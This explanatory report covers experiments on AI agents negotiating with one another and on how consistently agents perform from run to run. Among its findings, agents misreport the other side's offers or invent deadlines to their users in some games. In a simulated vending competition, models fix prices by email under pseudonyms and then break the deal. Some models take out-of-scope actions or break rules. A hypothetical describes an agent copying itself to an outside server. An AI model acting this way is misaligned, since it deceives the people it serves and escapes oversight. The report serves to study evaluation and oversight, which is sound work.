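In a benchmark, each model works on its own copy of the task, so one model's success doesn't affect the others' results. When agents buy, sell and negotiate with one another, each one's result also depends on how good the other side is. Two programming agents that both improve will both get more done, but if two negotiating agents improve equally, the price they agree on may not change at all, because it depends on how skilled they are relative to each other.

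### How a small edge adds up

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised to rate chess players, turns a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If d is the difference between the two sides' ratings and there are no draws:

chance that the stronger side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A side with a 100-point advantage wins about 64% of contests. It loses more than a third of the time, so a single contest is poor evidence of which side is better. Over 101 independent contests, luck largely averages out. The stronger side still has about a 64% chance of winning each one, but it finishes ahead about 99.8% of the time, and by 28 wins on average.

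A smaller advantage takes more contests to show up reliably in the overall result. A side with a 22-point lead, the spread among the top developers on Arena in March, wins only 53% of contests. It would be ahead after 101 contests about 74% of the time, and after 1,001 contests about 98% of the time. Few people negotiate a thousand deals in a year, but an agent that needs no approval could do so in a day. Delegation can therefore make a small difference in skill matter more by increasing the number of deals.

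Real deals differ from this calculation in two ways. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their results aren't independent. A trade can also benefit both sides, in which case the stronger agent gets a better price rather than a win.

### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured that advantage in a market for real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office's Slack channels. Once trading began, nobody could intervene, and the agents didn't ask the employees to approve anything.

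Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees didn't learn which until they had filled in a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

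In the mixed markets, people made about two more deals when Opus was their agent than when Haiku was, a large difference given that the average participant made between five and six deals per market. Anthropic also compared the prices of items that sold in more than one market. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

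The price estimates may overstate Opus's skill at haggling. As Anthropic points out, agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have done well partly by finding better opportunities. An item was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus listed it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

People rated their deals as almost equally fair whichever model had made them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to be statistically significant. The survey is good evidence that the disadvantage wasn't obvious, but the sample is too small to give more than weak support to the idea that people had no preference.

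The results come from a small group of volunteers employed by Anthropic, which made both models. They were trading with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market competitive. A stranger's agent might exploit a weak negotiator more aggressively. No one lost anything by being represented by Haiku, because the only goods that changed hands were those traded in an all-Opus market.

Project Deal also had no market in which people approved the deals, so it provides only half of the difference-of-differences test. It is evidence that a capability gap matters when agents have full control, but not that giving them control widened the gap. Approval might have saved a Haiku user from selling a bike for $38, but it would also have helped an Opus user whose agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

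A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had employees in six offices send agents to trade books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners, and better negotiating can't fix that problem.

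### Do other experiments agree?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had found a similar pattern without Anthropic's models. In their experiment, nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba negotiated the prices of real cars, electronics and homes, and each model played both buyer and seller. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller had an estimated wholesale cost.

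To estimate what a weak agent costs its owner, the study compared 39 deals that every pairing of models had completed. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. Compared with that pairing, buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker model accepted 7% to 14% less. The effect on profit can be much larger than the change in price. If a seller's costs are 80% of the price, a 14% discount eliminates 70% of the profit. Homes must dominate the averages, though, since the average deal was worth about $1.4 million.

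The largest recent test is by Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, who ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Liang and Xu measured how the two sides divided the gains from trade, meaning their combined profit. In one set of tests they paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, with these results for the buyer:

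| | Buyer's share when GPT-5.2 sells | Buyer's share when GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better in both roles, but the choice of seller mattered more. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini lowered a seller's result by 14 percentage points against a strong buyer and 7 against a weak one. The same replacement lowered a buyer's result by 10 points against a weak seller and 3 against a strong one. Zhu and Sun's team also found that weak sellers lost more than weak buyers. In Project Deal the two effects were nearly equal, so the difference between roles may depend on how the experimenters set up the negotiation.

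Stronger agents seem to win partly by holding out. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the two took slightly longer to agree than when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, and the seller earned an average of $931 instead of $680. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which compares 13 models, describes the same trade-off between speed and gains. ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds and got 55% of the gains, whereas GLM 5.1 took about five rounds and got at least 75%. But holding out can also lose sales. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro won an average of 73% of the gains when it made a sale, but it had the lowest rate of completed sales.

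### When the stronger model doesn't win

An agent's owner can also influence how long it holds out. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose per round of delay. When the two OpenAI models faced each other, the buyer got about 67% of the gains if it lost little per round and the seller lost a lot, and about 26% if the losses were reversed. That difference of about 40 points is more than twice the 17-point difference from swapping which side had the stronger model. This supports the view that resources can matter more than the model, since a company with plenty of cash can usually afford to wait longer.

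In Project Deal, by contrast, aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in the first place. The results probably differ because employees in Project Deal chose a bargaining style, while Liang and Xu changed what each side stood to lose by waiting. Style may still matter if people work hard enough on it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which participants repeatedly refined their agents' prompts, over about 120,000 negotiations. According to Liang and Xu, a later report on the competition, covering 182,812 negotiations, identified prompt strategy as a central influence on the results.

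A model can be good at buying and bad at selling. When Liang and Xu matched the three companies' strongest models against one another, these were their average shares of the gains:

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | about 60% | 27% |

Qwen did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer and much worse as a seller, so a single Elo rating couldn't describe either model well. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts who gets the better deal more reliably than its capability does. But all three models were their makers' flagships. The comparison shows that flagships can be very unequal negotiators, but it doesn't test whether a much weaker model from one company could beat a much stronger one from another.

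Better information can even be a disadvantage. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models in negotiations where one side knew more than the other. When only the seller was fully informed, the buyer got well over half of the gains with all five models, although game theory predicts that the seller will do better. The informed agent may have been too honest about what it knew. If so, an agent that is better at research won't necessarily get a better price, and developers who train their models to be honest may be weakening them as negotiators.

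### What a person adds

Unlike these experiments, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without human help. It covered 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games with eight models. In one condition, both agents worked alone from written instructions. In the other, one side's agent could consult its user throughout and needed the user's consent to close a deal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

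Having a user raised an agent's payout by 13.7% on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0%, while the newer and larger Claude Sonnet 5 gained a statistically insignificant 1.7%. Haiku gained more than Sonnet in all seven games. If this also holds when the two models face each other, removing the user would lower Haiku's payout more than Sonnet's and widen the gap between them.

The experiment is close to the full test, but each model negotiated only against a copy of itself. The simulated user may also have been a better negotiator than Haiku, in which case part of Haiku's gain came from a stronger model's advice. A real person who knows little about prices might help much less.

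The gain disappeared when the user gave only approval, replying with a stock message such as "I'll leave it to you". A user who gave advice at the start and then went quiet produced a gain of 7.0%, about half of the full effect. Users also had to rely on what their agents told them, and in 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misbehaved towards that user, for example by misreporting the other side's offer or inventing a deadline. An owner who approves every deal may therefore have less control than it seems.

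A person can also make a strong agent less effective. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI system that plays the game better than people do. The system either made suggestions, commented on the player's own ideas, or traded on the player's behalf. Players chose on each turn whether to use it. The groups' total gains rose significantly only when players could let the AI trade for them. In the other two versions, players often changed or ignored its advice.

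Together, the two experiments suggest that human involvement helps weak agents and holds back strong ones. If so, removing it would widen the gap, because weak agents would do worse and strong ones better. But the experiments are hard to compare, because one used simulated users and the other real people, and one measured an agent's own payout and the other a group's total gains.

The chip game also shows that a strong agent doesn't have to make others poorer. When some players let the AI trade for them, their unaided trading partners gained 21.6% more, because the AI proposed better trades for both sides. Stronger models also created more value overall in Liang and Xu's study. A weaker agent's owner can therefore get a smaller share than the other side and still be better off than if two weak agents had dealt with each other.

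### What could offset the advantage

Fixed prices would remove a strong agent's advantage in haggling, but they wouldn't help a weak agent find the right shop. In Project Deal, they might have eliminated Opus users' $2.68 and $2.45 advantages but still left them with more deals. None of these experiments tested fixed prices. Instead of fixing prices, sellers could use software to set a different price for each customer. Some buyers' agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* revealed their budgets when a seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price.

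Simple software could prevent the worst deals without a better model. Liang and Xu found that their weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions not to. Their strongest models never did so when negotiating with copies of themselves. A program that calculates the expected profit and blocks any loss-making contract would protect a weak agent's owner from these losses, but not from a mediocre price.

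Another possibility is to give everyone access to a strong agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals for a universal basic level of service and for credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says a solution is unlikely to be easy. Matching agents by ability could cut a weak agent's owner off from the best suppliers if those suppliers all used strong agents.

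Equal access wouldn't guarantee equal results. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes between whether people can use agents, how good their agents are, and how many they have. A company with a thousand copies of a model can approach far more suppliers than a household with one copy. Even when each side has one copy of the same model, one role may have an advantage. When Qwen3-Max negotiated against itself, the buyer took 91% of the gains. This advantage would even out for people who buy and sell equally often, but not for a small supplier that only sells.

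Customers could also switch to a better agent, which would put pressure on the makers of weak ones. But they would first have to notice that they were getting worse deals, and most people see only their own deal. Participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four markets and still had no clear preference. An independent tester could help by running the same negotiations with different models and publishing the prices, much as Anthropic did in its parallel markets.

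Not everyone would switch even then. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for agents depends partly on how users weigh better decisions against saved effort. Someone who makes six deals at Project Deal's prices would gain about $15 from the better model, plus whatever the extra deals are worth. A retailer negotiating with thousands of suppliers could gain enough to pay for the best model available, so large organisations would probably switch first. Their advantage would shrink as others followed, but everyone would then be paying for a stronger agent just to keep up with the others.

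The weaker side's last protection is that it can refuse a bad deal. In the negotiation experiments, a side that refused an offer lost at most the gains from that trade. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) removes this protection in a model where humans bargain with a much more capable AI and may lose some of what they already had if the bargaining fails. In a simplified version with invented figures, the weaker side can produce 40 alone, the stronger side can produce nothing alone, and together they can produce 100. Each side gets what it would have without an agreement, plus a share of the rest. If the weaker side's share is 30%, it receives 40 plus 30% of the remaining 60, or 58. If it would lose everything when a negotiation failed, it receives only 30% of 100, or 30, which is less than it had before the stronger side arrived. It would still accept, because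 refusing would leave it with nothing.

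## How much does one system vary from run to run?

An average over hundreds of negotiations can show which model gets better deals, but someone who sends an agent out once gets a single result. The same model may succeed at a task today and fail at it tomorrow. If this variation is as large as the difference between two models, knowing which one ranks higher doesn't help much in predicting what an unsupervised agent will do next.

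In November, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a pass rate of 40% on 30 tasks, with a 95% range of 24% to 56%. Two months earlier, Android Developers had given GPT-6 Astra 28%, with a range of 13% to 42%. The ranges are wide partly because there are only 30 tasks. But even if both pass rates are exactly right and the results are independent, Sonnet would succeed where Astra failed on 29% of tasks, and Astra would succeed where Sonnet failed on 17%. On the other 54%, the two would get the same result. Astra's runs came slightly closer to a complete solution on average (82% of the way, against 81% for Sonnet's), although fewer of them reached one.

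### Average success and consistency

Two agents with the same 70% success rate can differ greatly in consistency. One might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other might have a 70% chance of success on every task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 70% of tasks, but the second will do so on only about 17% (0.7^5 ≈ 0.168).

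Consistency can even reverse a ranking. Give the erratic agent a better average, an 80% chance on every task, and compare it with the consistent one:

| Situation | Consistent agent, 70% average | Erratic agent, 80% average |
|---|---|---|
| A person spots failures and allows up to five attempts | 70% | 99.97% |
| One attempt, nobody checks | 70% | 80% |
| Five successes in a row, nobody checks | 70% | 33% |

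The erratic agent leads the consistent one by 30 percentage points when a person catches its failures. Without that person, it leads by only 10 points on a single attempt, and it trails by 37 if it has to get the same job right every day of a working week. Removing the person takes away second chances, which helped the erratic agent but not the consistent one.

The consistent agent's owner can also learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person. That doesn't work for the erratic agent, because it might fail any task.

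### What repeated tests show

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They defined twelve measures of reliability in four groups: whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it still works when conditions change, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do.

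They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service. The researchers dropped the τ-bench tasks with known errors, which left 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where they could. The results still varied, partly because small rounding differences on busy servers can change what a model writes.

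For each task, they calculated:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With enough runs, the consistent 70% agent would average 1 across all tasks and the erratic one 0.16.

Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the scores for individual models. The table draws on its pages for Google's models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku:

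| Model and test | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible consistency at that accuracy | Share of the possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 76% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.35 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 79% |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.35 | 74% |

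The last two columns are needed because outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds 79% of the time can't be as erratic as one that succeeds half the time, so its lowest possible consistency score is higher. Google's Flash models gained 32 points of accuracy on GAIA, and their consistency score rose from 0.73 to 0.84. As a share of the range between the lowest and highest possible scores, however, it rose only from 73% to 76%. On τ-bench, OpenAI's share fell slightly while accuracy rose by 19 points, but with 26 tasks the fall could be chance. Most of the apparent gain in consistency therefore came from models getting more answers right.

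Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a problem and so vary more between attempts. However, some of the small models' consistency is of little use. Claude 3 Haiku's consistency score is nearly as high as GPT-5.2's, largely because it fails the same tasks every time.

GPT-5.5 was much more erratic on GAIA than on τ-bench. The tracker's pages for GPT-5.5 and GAIA list its accuracy there as 62.8% and its outcome consistency as 0.60. That consistency means that if we pick two of its five runs at random, one succeeded and the other failed on about 25% of the questions, compared with about 10% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A user with a single question is exposed to this variation, but it mostly cancels out over 165 questions, so the ranking of the two models is fairly safe. GPT-5.5's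 score on one complete run would typically be within about 3 points of its average, and Gemini is 16 points ahead.

Users also rarely ask for the same thing in the same words. When the researchers reworded the GAIA questions without changing their meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its original accuracy, while Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. Someone who sees that a chatbot has misunderstood can rephrase the request, but an agent working overnight may act on the misunderstanding for hours, so working unsupervised probably hurts the older model's performance more.

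An agent that can tell when it is likely to fail could ask for help at the right moment. To measure this, the researchers asked each agent how confident it was after every task, then worked out how often it gave a higher rating to a task it had solved than to one it had failed. Guessing would give 50%. On τ-bench, the figure was 57% for GPT-5.2 and 72% for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, it fell from 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer Gemini model failed much less often but was worse at picking out its failures. A company that relied on its agent to flag doubtful work might find the agent worse at this after an upgrade.

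In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list several ways they could be wrong. Agents would be perfectly reliable within three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but the researchers doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Consistency would also stop mattering if accuracy got high enough, but they put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Their experiments used only one harness per benchmark, which is a serious limitation because the harness can greatly change a model's score. They also tested none of the leading models released since the summer of 2026.

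### Do failures become more random?

An agent that makes the same mistake every time calls for different precautions from one that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure will dominate as models improve. They generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its errors using a standard formula from statistics:

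error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If a program passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The consistent agent with a 70% average therefore has an incoherence of zero, because it fails the same tasks every time. For the erratic agent with the same average, variance makes up 0.21 of the total error of 0.30, so its incoherence is 70%.

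Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, real software bugs and a questionnaire about AI safety. The share of a model's error that came from variance grew as the model reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern by itself, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate. A model may think for longer because it is already confused, so this doesn't prove that thinking for longer makes a model more incoherent. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

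Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Compared with smaller models' errors, theirs were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues saw it more clearly when they trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got bigger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

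Random errors are easier to remove when an agent only has to give an answer. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced its variance in proportion to the number of answers and left its bias unchanged. Averaging, like extra attempts, helps little once an agent has sent a payment or deleted a file. Variation can also build up over a long series of actions, and a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier mistakes may add to it.

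Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI will tend to look like industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. If they are right, checking the outcome of each run matters more than many people worried about catastrophe assume, and a system far ahead of the others would be less likely to use its lead for a hidden purpose.

However, their measure, the share of total error due to variance, can rise even when a model becomes steadier. On the GAIA results, it rises from about 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 19% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer model's results varied less between runs, but its total error fell proportionally more, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

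A more serious problem with the prediction is that random outcomes don't show that an agent has no consistent goal. An agent might try to copy itself to an outside server in every run, against its owner's wishes, and a security system might stop it two times out of three. By the formula, 67% of the error is variance, so the agent counts as mostly incoherent even though it had the same aim every time.

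Hägele and colleagues accept part of this. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't believe training rewarded the models for something else. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink. Their experiments are good evidence about how models fail at well-defined work, but much weaker evidence about whether a capable agent might pursue goals its owner doesn't want.

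### A year of running a vending machine

Exam questions and software faults are short tasks compared with running a business. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents could keep doing simple tasks for a long time by having them run a simulated vending machine. No single step was difficult, but the agents' performance often got worse as the simulation went on. The paper also notes that the skills involved, acquiring money and managing resources, could be used for harm.

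The current version covers a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent sets prices, orders stock, negotiates with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and handles late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, far more than the best models make.

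Small differences between runs can grow over time when an agent runs a business. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long after it makes them. If an agent can reinvest its money at 5% a week, a $100 mistake in the first week costs it more than $1,200 by the end of the year. One bad order in January could therefore lead to very different results for two runs of the same model, although the effect is limited because a single machine holds only so much stock.

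The newest results come from a version in which several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine on the same busy San Francisco street for a simulated year. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This can't be compared with the human estimate of $63,000, which is for a machine without rivals.

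An average balance doesn't show how often the best model wins. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one model would average $11,000 over a very large number of runs and another $9,000, and that each model's results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4,000. If each ran once, independently, the better model would finish ahead only about 64% of the time. A leaderboard that averaged five runs of each would rank them correctly about 79% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 22 runs of each, and every run uses many millions of tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

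An owner with one business gets only one run, while a large company with hundreds of businesses would get close to the average result, as it would over many negotiations. Keeping some money in reserve might therefore help the small business owner more than a better model would.

### Similar ability, different conduct

Final balances also don't show how the agents earned their money. In the competition on the San Francisco street, the models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began fixing prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon broke the deal by selling below it.

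Models that are about equally good at a job can differ in how often they break its rules. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had accuracies of 60% and 59%, but GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of cases and Gemini in about 14%. The rules included verifying a customer's identity and refunding the right amount. Another language model judged the violations, so the exact figures are uncertain. In simulated tests that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took serious out-of-scope actions in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

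Run-to-run variation makes bad conduct hard to find before release. If a model does something dangerous in 5% of runs, an evaluator who tests it five times has a 77% chance of missing the behavior, and would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a company then ran the model a thousand times a day, the behavior would occur about 50 times a day. If a second model behaved the same way in 30% of runs, the evaluator would have an 83% chance of seeing it in five runs. The safer model would probably pass a five-run test that the other would probably fail, and its owner might then leave it to work alone without knowing about the problem.
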